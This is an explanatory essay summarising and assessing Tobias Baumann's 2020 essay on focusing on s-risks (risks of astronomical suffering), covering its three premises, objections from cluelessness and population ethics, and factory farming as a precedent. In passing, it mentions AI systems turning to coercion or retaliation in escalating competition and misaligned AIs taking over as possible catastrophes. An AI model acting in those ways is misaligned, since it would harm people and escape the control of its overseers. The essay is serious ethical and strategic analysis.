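# Tobias Baumann's "Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks"

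## What the essay asks and how its argument is built

Tobias Baumann published the short essay *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* on October 21, 2020. An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than all that has existed on Earth. Baumann asks whether people who want to do good should make averting s-risks their main priority. He breaks the case for this focus into three premises and gives the arguments for and against each.

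Baumann writes that most of the arguments are not novel and that his contribution is to compile an "even-handed overview" of them. Many of the arguments therefore get a sentence or two and a link to a longer treatment by someone else. He is not a neutral party, since he and the writer Magnus Vinding co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, a non-profit whose top priority is to avoid worst-case futures. The essay appeared on the center's website.

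Baumann comes out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how they can help others most. To compare very different causes, they usually use expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. Suppose one project will certainly spare 100 animals from a year of pain, while another has a 1 percent chance of sparing 50,000. The second project has an expected value of 500 animals spared, so it counts as five times as good as the first, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Expected suffering is calculated the same way, by multiplying the suffering in each possible future by its probability and adding up the results. Much of the case for working on s-risks similarly relies on a small chance of preventing a very large amount of suffering.

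### What counts as an s-risk

In *S-risk FAQ*, Baumann (2017) gives the definition above, which compares an event's suffering with all the suffering in Earth's past. He also quotes an older definition, under which an s-risk is the risk of an event that would cause a "cosmically significant" amount of suffering, meaning an amount that is large compared with all the suffering we should expect in the future. An event could meet the first definition but not the second. If you expect the future to contain enormous suffering anyway, an event could cause far more suffering than Earth's history contains and still add little to the expected total.

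In late 2025 Baumann gave four examples of s-risks in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Facing Up to the Worst*. An oppressive global dictatorship could become so entrenched that nobody could escape or reform it. Malevolent people could use advanced technology for sadistic ends. Powerful AI systems in escalating competition could turn to coercion or retaliation. And people could create artificial beings that can suffer, then exploit or abuse them in enormous numbers. He adds that a dystopia is an s-risk only if the suffering is astronomical in scale, as it might be if it spread to other planets. Space travel is not strictly necessary, since Earth alone could come to hold vast numbers of sentient beings, as Baumann notes in a footnote to the 2020 essay.

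Baumann is wary of such lists. In *Tobias Baumann on Artificial Sentience and Reducing the Risk of Astronomical Suffering*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, he said that any specific example may sound far-fetched and that most s-risks are probably ones nobody has thought of. The plainest example he gave there was humanity settling space and taking factory farming along, which would require no new kind of villain or mind.

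S-risks are easy to confuse with existential risks, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as risks that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Extinction risk, the risk that humanity dies out, is one example. Baumann shows in the FAQ how the two categories overlap. An uncontrolled AI could be both kinds of risk. An empty universe would be an existential catastrophe without suffering. A civilisation could also fulfil its potential while running computer programs with parts that suffer, which would be an s-risk but not an existential risk. These classifications depend on what "potential" means. If you think that only a future without severe suffering would fulfil humanity's potential, then every s-risk is also an existential risk.

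Mat Rozas, of the University of Santiago de Compostela, criticizes the definition in *Review of the book* (2023). The review discusses *Avoiding the Worst*, the 2022 book in which Baumann covers the essay's subject at greater length. According to Rozas, the book defines an s-risk as a risk of a future in which total suffering is astronomical and unprecedented in scale. Rozas objects to the words "unprecedented" and "total".

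Rozas objects to "unprecedented" because nobody can say exactly where a bad future becomes an s-risk, and because the word excludes too much. By that standard, the rise of industrial animal farming would not have counted as an s-risk coming true. He would rather apply "s-risk" to any possible future that may bring about substantial amounts of suffering.

Rozas uses a thought experiment to object to "total". Humanity's descendants spread through the universe in exponentially growing numbers, and all of them have wonderful lives, except that each feels a very mild unpleasant sensation for some minutes. With enough people, those minutes add up to an astronomical total, so this happy universe counts as a very serious s-risk. One could instead look at average wellbeing, or count the lives that hold more bad than good. Rozas admits that these alternatives also have unpalatable implications, but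 sees no obvious reason to think that totals are the least bad choice.

The happy universe does little damage to the 2020 essay. Baumann argues there for giving priority to severe suffering and other large-scale harm, and a mild sensation is not severe, however many people feel it. (He does not say how bad an experience has to be before it counts as severe, so some vagueness remains.)

Baumann told the Future of Life Institute that the exact amount of suffering required for an s-risk is "not so important", since it should be clear which futures he has in mind. In another footnote to the essay, he says that the scenarios need not be very extreme, only plausible enough and significantly worse in expectation than, for example, the suffering of wild animals on Earth. That standard is looser than the official definition, and it partly answers Rozas's complaint about the threshold. But Baumann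 cannot count every future with substantial suffering as an s-risk, because preventing s-risks would then just mean preventing substantial suffering, and his third premise would have no content.

### Three premises and how they combine

The case for a focus on s-risks, as Baumann lays it out, rests on these claims:

1. Longtermism: we should focus on improving the long-term future, and not on helping those who are alive now or will be soon.
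2. Suffering focus: we should give avoiding severe suffering or other large-scale harm priority over other goals, such as a flourishing future for humanity.
3. Worst-case focus: if we want to reduce expected future suffering, we do best to concentrate on preventing particularly bad outcomes.

Longtermists care about the long-term future but can have different goals for it, such as ensuring that humanity survives or making a good future better. Adding the suffering focus sets the goal of reducing future suffering. This doesn't settle the strategy, because most future suffering might occur in fairly ordinary futures where something like factory farming continues. The strategy becomes preventing s-risks only once the worst-case focus is added.

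People can reject the argument at any of these points, and their priorities will differ depending on where they do. Someone who cares most about suffering but rejects longtermism might campaign against today's factory farms. A longtermist who doesn't prioritize suffering might work to prevent extinction. According to Baumann, someone who accepts longtermism and the suffering focus but wholly rejects the worst-case focus would try to make a future entirely free of suffering more likely.

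Baumann stresses that accepting these premises is a matter of degree, and that how much effort s-risks deserve depends on how far you accept each one. A strong longtermist holds that work on the far future is orders of magnitude more important than work on the present, while a moderate one might aim to leave civilisation in a better state one or two centuries from now. Someone can believe that happiness can in principle outweigh suffering, but that it takes a great deal of happiness to do so. One can also give weight to moderately bad futures rather than focusing only on the most extreme ones.

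Baumann's own views are also a matter of degree. In a 2021 Sentience Institute interview, *Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering on moral circle expansion*, he called himself "maybe 80% sold" on longtermism. He found it obvious that future beings matter as much as present ones, but had doubts about the empirical question of whether working on the long-term future is the best way to help. He also said that it makes sense to concentrate on extreme scenarios to some degree, but not to fix on a single one.

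Baumann points out that some projects, such as improving the political system or reducing malevolence, look good across many scenarios and moral views. The question of whether to focus on s-risks matters less for people working on these projects, who can leave the premises unsettled for quite a while.

An argument that needs three premises at once also calls for caution, because all three together can be unlikely even when each is likely on its own. If a reader thinks each premise is 70 percent likely to be right, and the premises are independent, her credence in all three together should be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. She should therefore think that the argument as a whole probably fails. These numbers are only an illustration and don't come from the essay. Baumann comes closest to this point when he warns of "belief digitisation", the habit of treating a plausible assumption as certain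 and so losing track of how the uncertainties add up.

The figure of 0.34 assumes that the three premises are independent. With a credence of 0.7 in each, the credence in all three could be as low as 0.1, if no two premises can be false together, or as high as 0.7, if the premises are either all true or all false. The right figure is probably a bit above 0.34. Baumann notes that a distaste for speculative reasoning counts against both longtermism and the worst-case focus, so a reader who gets past it in one case is more likely to get past it in the other.

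A credence of 0.34 can still be enough to act on. Suppose an hour of work on s-risks does ten times as much good as an hour of the best alternative if all three premises hold, and no good if any fails. Its expected value is 0.34 × 10, or 3.4, compared with 1 for the alternative. If the advantage is only twofold, the expected value is about 0.7 and the alternative is better. The two options are equal when the advantage is just under threefold.

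This calculation understates the case for s-risk work in one respect, since preventing a moral catastrophe would presumably do some good even if one of the premises were false. It also overstates the case, because it treats credence in a moral view like an ordinary empirical probability and measures good on a single scale across moral views that disagree about what is good. Another problem is that if the assumed advantage is a millionfold, even a minuscule credence is enough to justify the focus on s-risks. This is the Pascalian worry about focusing on worst cases.

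Within the worst-case focus, combining probabilities can also raise the overall probability instead of lowering it. The Center for Reducing Suffering calls s-risks disjunctive, meaning that they could come about through many independent pathways, any one of which would be enough. If there were ten such pathways, each with a 1 percent chance of leading to catastrophe (these figures are also invented), the chance of at least one catastrophe would be a little under 10 percent. This is a fair reply to someone who finds each scenario far-fetched, but it doesn't address doubts about longtermism or the suffering focus, because having more pathways doesn't make either more credible.

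Baumann concludes that each of the three premises is "plausible, but not unassailable", and he endorses moderate versions of them but not strong ones. He finds the case for giving s-risks moderate priority convincing, and he thinks further work on them is valuable, though not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work.

Little of the essay is about AI, which may surprise readers who come to it from debates about AI. Baumann mentions artificial sentience twice, once in a footnote, and his main evidence that large moral catastrophes happen is factory farming. In the FAQ, he says that s-risks do not depend on AI, since humans could spread wild animal suffering to other planets without it. He told the Sentience Institute in 2021 that he was fairly skeptical of the stronger claims that AI would arrive very soon and shape everything from a single point in history.

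Baumann compares a focus on s-risks with several other goals, not only with preventing extinction. Within longtermism, the alternatives he lists are ensuring human survival, securing a period of long reflection in which humanity would work out its values before doing anything irreversible, making utopia more likely, and improving the future according to compromise values or common-sense morality. Helping people and animals who are alive today is another alternative, and the argument must rely on longtermism to give s-risks priority over it.

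### Baumann's position after 2020

Two years later, Baumann used the essay's outline for the middle of a book, *Avoiding the Worst*. When he announced it in October 2022, he wrote that he had aimed it mainly at longtermist effective altruists, because he felt they somewhat neglected s-risks and because no single comprehensive introduction existed. Three chapters cover the long-term future, the reduction of suffering and worst-case outcomes in turn, and a fourth covers cognitive biases. The last part discusses what to do, with chapters on moral advocacy, politics and emerging technologies.

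The book's tone is firmer than the essay's, at least in the publisher's description of *Avoiding the Worst*, according to which Baumann argues that we have "strong reasons" to consider reducing s-risks a top priority. Rozas also reports that Baumann puts the probability of s-risks at no lower than one in a thousand, a figure the essay doesn't give. These differences are little evidence that his view changed much. A top priority need not be the only one, book descriptions are written to attract readers, and Rozas reports that Baumann still warns about how hard it is to predict the long-term effects of what we do. The summary of his 2017 introduction to s-risks, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Publications*, already recommends treating them as a top priority, so the 2020 essay is more cautious than both the earlier introduction and the later book.

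*Facing Up to the Worst*, from late 2025, invites readers to a six-week introductory fellowship on s-risks, and in it Baumann makes a point of welcoming sceptics. He writes that s-risks may distract from suffering that is happening now, that we may be clueless about how to influence the long-term future, and that the more speculative scenarios may rely on tiny probabilities of fantastical outcomes. These are doubts about longtermism and the worst-case focus. He raises none about the suffering focus, presumably because he expects applicants to share it already, although in 2020 he discussed that premise as fully as the others.

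He then says that it is "perfectly legitimate" for participants to decide that s-risks are too unlikely or too intractable to be a top priority, but only after carefully considering the different pathways to worst-case outcomes and the possible countermeasures. That is reasonable for people who have signed up for six weeks of study, but it is a lot to ask of everyone else, who must choose among many causes and cannot study each one that closely before setting it aside.

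## First premise: giving priority to the long-term future

### The case for longtermism

Baumann argues for longtermism in two steps. The first is the moral claim that a being's wellbeing matters just as much whether it lives now or in ten thousand years. The second is the forecast that those who will live in later centuries and millennia vastly outnumber, in expectation, those who are alive now or will be in the coming decades. So if we want to help others as effectively as we can, we should focus on the long-term future, when most of them will live.

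In *How to neglect the long term*, the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson gives the same reasoning with dates. Someone's wellbeing has the same value whether they are born in 1960 or 2960. So if far more people are born between 2100 and 100,000 than between 2000 and 2100, influencing the later group potentially has far higher stakes. But Wilkinson says that helping an earlier person and helping a later one are equally important only "if we can do so with equal ease and predictability", and most of the dispute is over that condition.

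The moral step only has to hold approximately. Baumann notes that people who discount the future can still be longtermists if their discount rate is small enough. With a steady population and a discount rate of 1 percent a year, the whole future counts for as much as 100 years at today's value, which leaves little reason to prioritize the long-term future. At 0.001 percent, the whole future counts for as much as 100,000 years.

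### Why the far future is hard to influence

Baumann's main argument against the premise is that we can't predict how to make the far future better. A charity that treats sick people can count how many recover and change its methods if too few do, but people trying to improve the 25th century will never get such feedback. At worst, we face cluelessness, meaning we can't tell whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad on balance.

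Later people can also undo what we achieve, and Baumann thinks they often will. If a law protecting artificial minds from abuse had a 10 percent chance of repeal each decade, its chance of staying in force for 500 years would be 0.9^50, or about half a percent. Baumann sets aside the possibility of lock-in, where some arrangement becomes permanent.

Our successors may be better placed than we are to solve their own problems, in which case our comparative advantage is in working on present problems. This objection is weaker for s-risks than for many other long-term problems, because the people running a future equivalent of factory farming, for example, might be able to end it but not want to.

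### Does the size of the future cancel out?

Baumann's remaining objection is to the argument from numbers, which looked like the safest part of the case. A bigger future has more beings to help, but it also has more agents shaping it, which dilutes our influence. Suppose N agents share control of the future equally, and the amount at stake grows in proportion to N. Each agent then controls 1/N of the outcome, so one agent's expected effect is N × 1/N = 1, however large N is.

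Baumann had set this out more fully in a 2019 post, *Thoughts on longtermism*. He compared it to choosing between state and federal politics, where federal policy affects more people but each campaigner has less influence over it. He set aside the exception of majority votes, in which the chance that one vote matters depends on how close the result is, so a larger electorate need not dilute anyone's influence. He also showed how dilution could be used to argue against longtermism. If it makes short-term and long-term work equally valuable at the outset, the difficulty of predicting the long-term future then favours short-term work.

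Baumann replies that generations don't share control equally. If the future is long or large, almost all agents will live after us. We can influence them but they can't influence us, so the present generation is a bottleneck for everything that comes later.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are 10 billion people now and 10<sup>20</sup> in the future. If all of them had equal shares of control over what happens, each of us could affect about one person's worth of wellbeing, because the size of the future population would cancel out. But if everyone alive today jointly holds only a millionth of the control over what happens later, each of us has 10<sup>−16</sup> of it, and multiplying by 10<sup>20</sup> gives 10,000 people's worth.

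But that millionth has to last. If each century's people keep 90 percent of the influence they inherit and overwrite the rest, about 0.003 percent of our influence remains after 100 centuries. After 1,000 centuries the fraction is around 10<sup>−46</sup>, and no plausible population could make up for that. The bottleneck reply therefore weakens the dilution objection, but it can restore the premise only if the drift stops at some point.

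Baumann himself wrote in 2019 that we could have a vastly larger impact if civilisation eventually reached a steady state, with values and their relative influence locked in. He found this plausible enough to give us significant influence in expectation, though he agreed with the economist Robin Hanson that values will keep drifting for the foreseeable future. In the 2020 essay he repeats the bottleneck reply but mentions lock-in only in passing, which weakens the argument. He was also agnostic about whether people in the 21st century have more influence than those in the 20th or 22nd, who would also be early relative to a spacefaring civilisation.

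### If humanity may not last

While dilution depends on how many agents will shape the future, the philosopher David Thorstad asks how long the future will be. In *High risk, low reward*, he disputes the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, without rejecting expected value or consequentialism. He starts from a model by the philosopher Toby Ord in which every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which equals the value of four centuries like ours if the risk is 20 percent per century, and 999 if it is 0.1 percent.

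Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for all the later ones, which comes to v/r. Multiplying this by the increase in the chance of survival gives f × v, which does not depend on r. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk was 20 percent or 2 percent, and eliminating it is worth only one century.

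Thorstad then looks for assumptions that would restore the astronomical value. If the value of each century grows with the square of the time elapsed, a 10 percent cut in a 20 percent risk is still worth only 4.5 centuries like ours. The most promising assumption is a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but soon falls to almost nothing. If the risk is 20 percent for two centuries and 0.01 percent from then on, the same cut is worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the cut is worth a tenth of a century. Thorstad considers several reasons to expect a short time of perils, such as growing wisdom or the settlement of space, and finds them inconclusive. He leaves aside the possibility that AI will end the time of perils.

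The cap of one century doesn't apply to s-risk work, which aims to make the future better rather than longer. If someone could prevent one unit of suffering in every century civilisation lasts, the expected total would be four units at an extinction risk of 20 percent per century and 999 at 0.1 percent. So a higher extinction risk lowers the expected value of s-risk work too, and Thorstad expects the same for other longtermist projects. This is less of a problem for Baumann than for most longtermists, because he doubts that extinction risk is unusually high now. The calculation also leaves out catastrophes in which humanity disappears but suffering continues, as it might under an uncontrolled AI.

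### Cluelessness and unawareness

These objections make our influence on the far future look small or short-lived. Cluelessness is a worse problem, because we may not know whether our influence does good or harm. William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, usually replies that the unforeseeable harms and benefits cancel out, so we can act on the effects we can estimate.

Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that they don't cancel. His concern is that we are unaware of some outcomes and can picture others only coarsely, such as "misaligned AIs take over", which covers futures of very different value. He argues that to prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could weigh up all the consequences, would give the first a higher expected value. He thinks our understanding of consequences on the largest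 scale is too coarse to provide such a reason, and concludes that impartial altruism gives us no reason to prefer any action over any other.

He points out that not knowing the net direction of the unknown effects is different from knowing that they balance. Discovering one new consideration would give us evidence about the others and break the symmetry. He also notes that people in effective altruism have repeatedly found considerations that reversed their view of whether a project was good.

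This argument doesn't by itself favor helping those alive now, because a donation to a clinic also has effects over centuries that nobody can foresee. It favors near-term causes only if we also ignore the effects we are clueless about and judge actions by the rest. DiGiovanni mentions this option but doesn't base his argument on it.

Magnus Vinding, Baumann's co-founder at the Center for Reducing Suffering, replied in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026). He criticises the maximality rule, which the philosopher Andreas Mogensen had used in *Maximal Cluelessness* to question effective altruists' priorities. Under this rule, one action beats another only if it has the higher expected value on every admissible way of making our vague probabilities precise. Vinding imagines a group of beings who face torture for life. We can do nothing, or take an action whose expected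 effect could be anything from a nanosecond of extra torture to sparing them the whole ordeal. The rule favours neither option, which is hard to believe.

Vinding suggests treating justification as a matter of degree. To compare an action with doing nothing, he takes the range of its expected values and divides the midpoint by half the width. If the range runs from −1 to 99, the midpoint is 49 and half the width is 50, so the score is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. This fits the torture case well, but the method is much less helpful for the far future. If an action does a known good of 10 and its long-run effects range from −10,000 to 10,000, it scores 0.001. Vinding accepts that scores close to zero may be too vague for us to judge which option is better.

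He had entered the essay in a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, where it came joint second out of 76. According to *Results cluelessness critiques competition*, one judge liked the idea of graded preferences but thought the ends of these ranges were too fuzzy in practice to yield even a graded verdict. The judges also withheld a prize of up to $50,000 and said their minds had not changed significantly. Since DiGiovanni and Mogensen were two of the three judges, the panel's verdict is weak evidence about who is right. Vinding has a good case against the maximality rule, but he has yet to show that any particular long-term project scores well above zero.

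### Saving money, or aiming a century or two ahead

Baumann doesn't think the difficulties make it futile to try to improve the long-term future. One fallback he offers is patient philanthropy, which means saving and investing money until better opportunities to spend it arise. He adds that influence may be easier to build over a long period, through investments and movement-building, than to exert at short notice on systems that are already rigid.

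Some hypothetical figures illustrate the appeal of saving money to spend later. At 5 percent a year after inflation, money grows about 130-fold in a century. If there is also a 2 percent chance each year of losing the whole fund, because it is confiscated or its trustees use it for other purposes, the expected growth is still about 17-fold. Thorstad observes that high existential risk makes saving less valuable, but a 20 percent risk over the century would reduce the expected growth by only another fifth.

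A bigger worry is that an s-risk could become irreversible before the money is spent. A fund is of little use against a dictatorship that nobody can reform any more. DiGiovanni also doesn't think that leaving the problem to better-informed successors avoids cluelessness. Vinding, who is closer to Baumann here, favours research and flexible resources such as money and capable people, partly because they would let us act on considerations that nobody has discovered yet. DiGiovanni answered that building up such resources probably has large side effects, for instance on what gets locked in. Vinding accepts that there are side effects but denies that they rule out a comparison.

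Baumann's other fallback is to improve the state of civilisation one or two centuries from now, which "hopefully translates" into better outcomes in the very long term. If it doesn't, the improvement may well still be worth working for, but the argument from vast numbers no longer supports it. Ten billion people at a time, each living for 80 years, makes about 25 billion lives over two centuries, roughly three times the number of people alive today. If the improvement does last for millennia, the objections about drift and dilution apply again.

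Vinding gives another defence of the middle distance in an earlier essay, *Reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*. He imagines someone who gives 95 percent credence to a consequentialism that counts all effects and 5 percent to one that counts only those we can realistically assess. If we are clueless about which actions are best on the first view, this person should act on the second. In one of his toy models, which combines a discount rate with steady population growth, 99 percent of the value we can influence lies within the next 700 years. With the faster growth that space settlement might bring, nearly all of it lies within 10,000 years.

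DiGiovanni objected that the verdict can depend on how far into the future we count effects. A donation to make slaughter more humane might reduce suffering at first, then raise meat prices and so lead to more wild animal suffering later. The donation looks good over a short horizon but may look bad over a longer one. Unless we have a reason to choose one horizon over the other, we are again clueless about whether the donation is good.

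### Who else will do the work

Even a good long-term cause may not need more people. Baumann thinks s-risks look highly neglected because few people work on them, though he notes that the same is true of helping wild animals or invertebrates.

Figures from late 2026 support Baumann's view. The Center for Reducing Suffering had about three full-time staff and was trying to raise $100,000 by March 2027 to hire one or two researchers, who would look for ways to reduce s-risks through AI or space governance. It was also preparing a working group on s-risks and AI governance. The Center on Long-Term Risk, another non-profit, had taken on four outside researchers since June, according to its *Research Affiliates Program* page (2026). It lists 46 grants from a fund that Baumann helps manage, and the latest three were for $5,000 or less.

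The field looks larger if we count people who work on related problems without calling them s-risks. Forethought, a research non-profit, sought $3.9 million in its *2025 Fundraiser*, partly for work on AI-enabled coups, digital rights and space governance. A coup could lead to the kind of entrenched dictatorship that Baumann counts among the s-risks.

Baumann also warns that if later generations will work on preventing s-risks, the cause is less neglected than it looks today. How much we can rely on them depends on who would suffer. Everyone has a motive to prevent a future in which population growth leaves all people on the edge of subsistence. But if the victims are animals or artificial minds, perhaps only a minority will care, in which case the current level of neglect is a better guide to the future level.

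Baumann suggests that relatively few people can work productively on s-risks. Research on how the long-term future might go requires highly abstract reasoning across many disciplines and a strong drive to find out how best to reduce suffering. People with both arguably have a comparative advantage in s-risks, though he adds that not all of the work is theoretical.

There is a good case that AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, are better placed to reduce s-risks that involve AI than people who came to s-risks through moral philosophy. Concrete safeguards are likely to depend on how advanced systems are designed and trained, which alignment researchers know more about. Their influence may also last longer, because an AI system that keeps pursuing the same goals as circumstances change would carry its designers' choices further into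 the future than most laws or institutions could.

Comparative advantage, though, depends on what else a person could do, not just on how good they are at the work. Suppose an alignment researcher could do 10 units of good on s-risks or 20 on alignment, while an abstract thinker could do 4 on s-risks or 2 elsewhere. The alignment researcher is better at both jobs, but the abstract thinker has the comparative advantage in s-risks. So Baumann could be right about people like himself even if alignment researchers would do the work better. However, the Center is looking for specialists in AI and space governance, which suggests that abstract reasoning is no longer what it most lacks.

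## Second premise: giving priority to suffering, and what follows for preventing extinction

Baumann describes two ways a longtermist can come to prioritize suffering. She may believe, on moral grounds, that suffering weighs more than happiness. Or she may believe, on empirical grounds, that the future may go so badly that people with quite different moral views should all put preventing large-scale harm first. The two can be combined, since the less weight she gives to suffering, the more pessimistic about the future she has to be to prioritize it.

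### Moral views that give priority to suffering

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views. The most famous is negative utilitarianism, the view that we should minimise total suffering. Simon Knutsson and Magnus Vinding also include some strands of Buddhist ethics, such as the 8th-century philosopher Shantideva's teaching that we should "dispel the pains of all".

On a moderate view, happiness can outweigh suffering, but it takes a lot of happiness to do so. On a lexical view, some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can make up for it. According to the Asymmetry, adding a miserable life makes the world worse, but adding a happy one doesn't make it better. Almost everyone who will live in the far future has yet to be born, so a longtermist who accepts the Asymmetry has strong reason to prevent miserable lives and little reason to bring about happy ones. Baumann thinks that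 finding the Asymmetry more credible than its rivals could be enough to justify a focus on s-risks.

Baumann's own intuitions are less moderate than the essay's position. In a Q&A on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter asked why he had said in a poll that no amount of happiness could make up for a day of drowning in lava. Baumann replied that he had answered only for himself, and that the abstract prospect of bliss doesn't evoke a strong desire in him. He added that people don't need this view to prioritise s-risks, because a finite but fairly high exchange rate between happiness and suffering can be enough.

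### Objections from happy lives and mild pains

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2016), in *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, argues that the Asymmetry seems intuitive only because people confuse it with weaker claims. Nobody has a duty to have children, but a happy child's existence may still be good, just as the welfare of the poor matters even though we have no duty to give them all our money. Pregnancy and parenthood are a lot to ask of anyone, whereas not creating a miserable child normally requires no sacrifice.

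Chappell removes this difference in burden by imagining that a colony of flourishing people will come into existence in a distant, otherwise inaccessible realm unless you pick and eat a particular apple. He thinks you clearly have good reason to leave the apple alone. If so, the existence of happy people is worth something in itself.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Chappell's "Rethinking the Asymmetry"* suggests that we may call happy lives good because they benefit others. This is less convincing for the colony than for ordinary lives, because nobody else can reach the colony in Chappell's example. The Center also asks whether the colonists will experience grief, pain and death, as even the most fortunate people do now. If they will, it sees a case for eating the apple.

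Its better reply is that money and effort spent on creating happy lives could have gone into preventing extreme suffering, whereas sparing an apple uses neither. Chappell doesn't show that creating happy lives is ever the better use. He also accepts a "Weak Asymmetry", on which we have more reason to prevent bad lives than to create good ones, and this is easily compatible with a moderate focus on suffering.

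In *Against negative utilitarianism* (2022), Johan Gustafsson argues against the most extreme of these views. He compares two outcomes for the same people. In one, everyone enjoys a century of pure bliss and then feels a pinprick. In the other, one person endures a century of torture and everyone else feels neither pleasure nor pain. If the torture is as bad as a billion pinpricks (an invented figure), a negative utilitarian has to choose the torture once the population exceeds a billion.

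In its *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, the Center points out that a lexical view avoids this result because it holds that no number of pinpricks is as bad as torture. It adds that classical utilitarians, who weigh happiness and suffering equally, must also accept a century of torture for one person if enough others each gain a tiny pleasure. This comparison removes a reason to prefer classical to negative utilitarianism, but it doesn't defend negative utilitarianism against someone who rejects both.

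Gustafsson raises another objection to lexical views. Suppose we must choose between two outcomes. In one, everyone has a century of bliss, followed for one person by the briefest and mildest pain that counts as severe. In the other, everyone has a century of pain just below that level. A lexical view with a sharp threshold favours the century of pain, which is very hard to accept. Vinding (2020), in *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, replies that lexical views don't need an abrupt break. Baumann says the same in the thread, where he finds it quite possible that happiness can outweigh a minute in lava but not a day.

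A day has 1,440 minutes, though, so either one particular minute makes the difference or the boundary is vague. Vagueness is the more attractive option, and we accept it for words like "heap" and "bald". But it leaves the view with no clear answer for a wide range of severe suffering, which is where anyone setting priorities would most want one.

### Whether happiness can make up for a tortured life

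Andreas Mogensen arrives at a lexical view from premises that look much less extreme. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, starts from two claims:

1. There is some number of lives of terrible torture that is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. However many happy lives we add to the world, adding enough lives that are not worth living alongside them makes the world worse overall.

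He also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the ranking is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking.

The first claim says that for some number of tortured lives, no number of barely bad lives is as bad. It follows that a single tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad ones. If one tortured life were no worse than, for example, 1,000 barely bad lives, then ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten trillion barely bad ones, and the first claim would be false. The second claim says that for any population of happy people, adding these people together with enough barely bad lives would make things worse. One tortured life is worse than that number of barely bad lives, so adding it with the happy people would also make things worse. Therefore, no amount of happiness can make up for one tortured life.

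Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion. He thinks its most serious problem is that it seems to make extinction desirable, since the future will almost certainly contain some tortured lives. Giving up the assumption that we can rank any two populations helps little. One can reject the first claim and accept that enough barely bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of agony, or reject the second and hold that some lives are so good that no number of barely bad lives can outweigh them.

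The Center objects in *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* that the conclusion compares tortured lives only with happy ones. Someone could accept that conclusion and also think that killing people, or thwarting their wish to live, is comparably bad. Humanity might also abolish suffering, or prevent more of it than it causes. And the Center doubts that extinction would be so bad if it happened because everyone chose not to have children.

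The objection is logically correct, but the scale of the future weakens it. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10<sup>28</sup> expected future people. If one in a billion billion of them had a tortured life, there would be ten billion such lives, more than the number of people extinction would kill today. So a person who counts one killing as equal to one tortured life would still have to hope that humanity prevents much suffering elsewhere. A moderate view doesn't face this problem, because it also counts the happiness of everyone else.

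Vinding raises the opposite worry in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*. A very large civilisation could contain trillions of beings in extreme and constant suffering, even if they were a small minority. He asks whether any amount of good elsewhere could outweigh that. Answering yes also has unwelcome implications, as does every view in population ethics.

### What the public thinks

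Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants on how people weigh happy lives against unhappy ones. On average, participants thought a population needed more happy than unhappy people to be good overall. But they considered it good to create new happy people as well as bad to create new unhappy ones, so they did not accept the Asymmetry.

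In *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, the Center describes an experiment in which Americans compared civilisations that would last for millions of years and differed only in size. The pairs were 1,000 and 10,000 people, 1 million and 10 million, and 1 billion and 10 billion. When everyone was unhappy, participants preferred the smaller civilisation, and this preference grew stronger as the numbers increased. When everyone was happy, they preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but their preference for the larger civilisation weakened as the numbers increased, and they preferred 1 billion people to 10 billion. The median ideal size for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million.

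A pilot study with 172 participants found a much steeper exchange rate. Participants said how many happy people a new world would need, alongside 10 who suffer, before they would press a button to create it. The median answer was 1,000, or 100 happy people for each one who suffers.

The Center concludes that representative governments would prioritize preventing vast unhappy populations over creating vast happy ones. The size experiment supports that, although none of its populations was astronomical and some participants may have worried about overcrowding despite being told not to. It is much weaker evidence about what is right. Caviola and colleagues also found that participants judged it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if the newcomers raised average welfare. People who make that judgement are not reliable guides to population ethics, and when prompted to reflect,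 they shifted towards the population with the better total welfare.

Evolution gives another good reason not to infer a precise exchange rate between happiness and suffering from our present feelings. An animal loses more potential offspring from a fatal injury than it gains from any single success, so natural selection may have made our pains stronger than our pleasures. With better technology, the best possible pleasure might turn out to be as intense as the worst possible pain. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* questions the justification for treating the two as equal, and suggests that no experience is better than a completely undisturbed state of mind, though few people will go that far. Still, the evolutionary objection doesn't show that the right exchange rate is one to one.

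### How badly the future may go

The empirical route is for people who aren't persuaded by any of this. Baumann begins with reasons for optimism. Better technology should make it easier to get what we want without causing suffering. Many people try to do good, while few actively want to do harm. The world has also been improving by many measures.

Factory farming is his main counterexample. American farmers raised nearly 9 billion chickens for meat in 2007, according to figures that Mogensen collects. The birds had an average of 0.7 square feet each at slaughter, and in one study about 28 percent of the birds had some pain from leg problems. These farms grew because new technology made meat cheaper and most buyers were indifferent to the animals, not because anyone set out to be cruel, so a shortage of malicious people is not much protection against such suffering. Baumann thinks cultured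 meat may replace factory farms within a century, but he considers it a bad sign that they arose at all.

Baumann sees them as a precedent for what could happen to artificial minds. It is uncertain whether such minds could suffer, but if there were astronomical numbers of them, even a 5 percent chance would matter a great deal.

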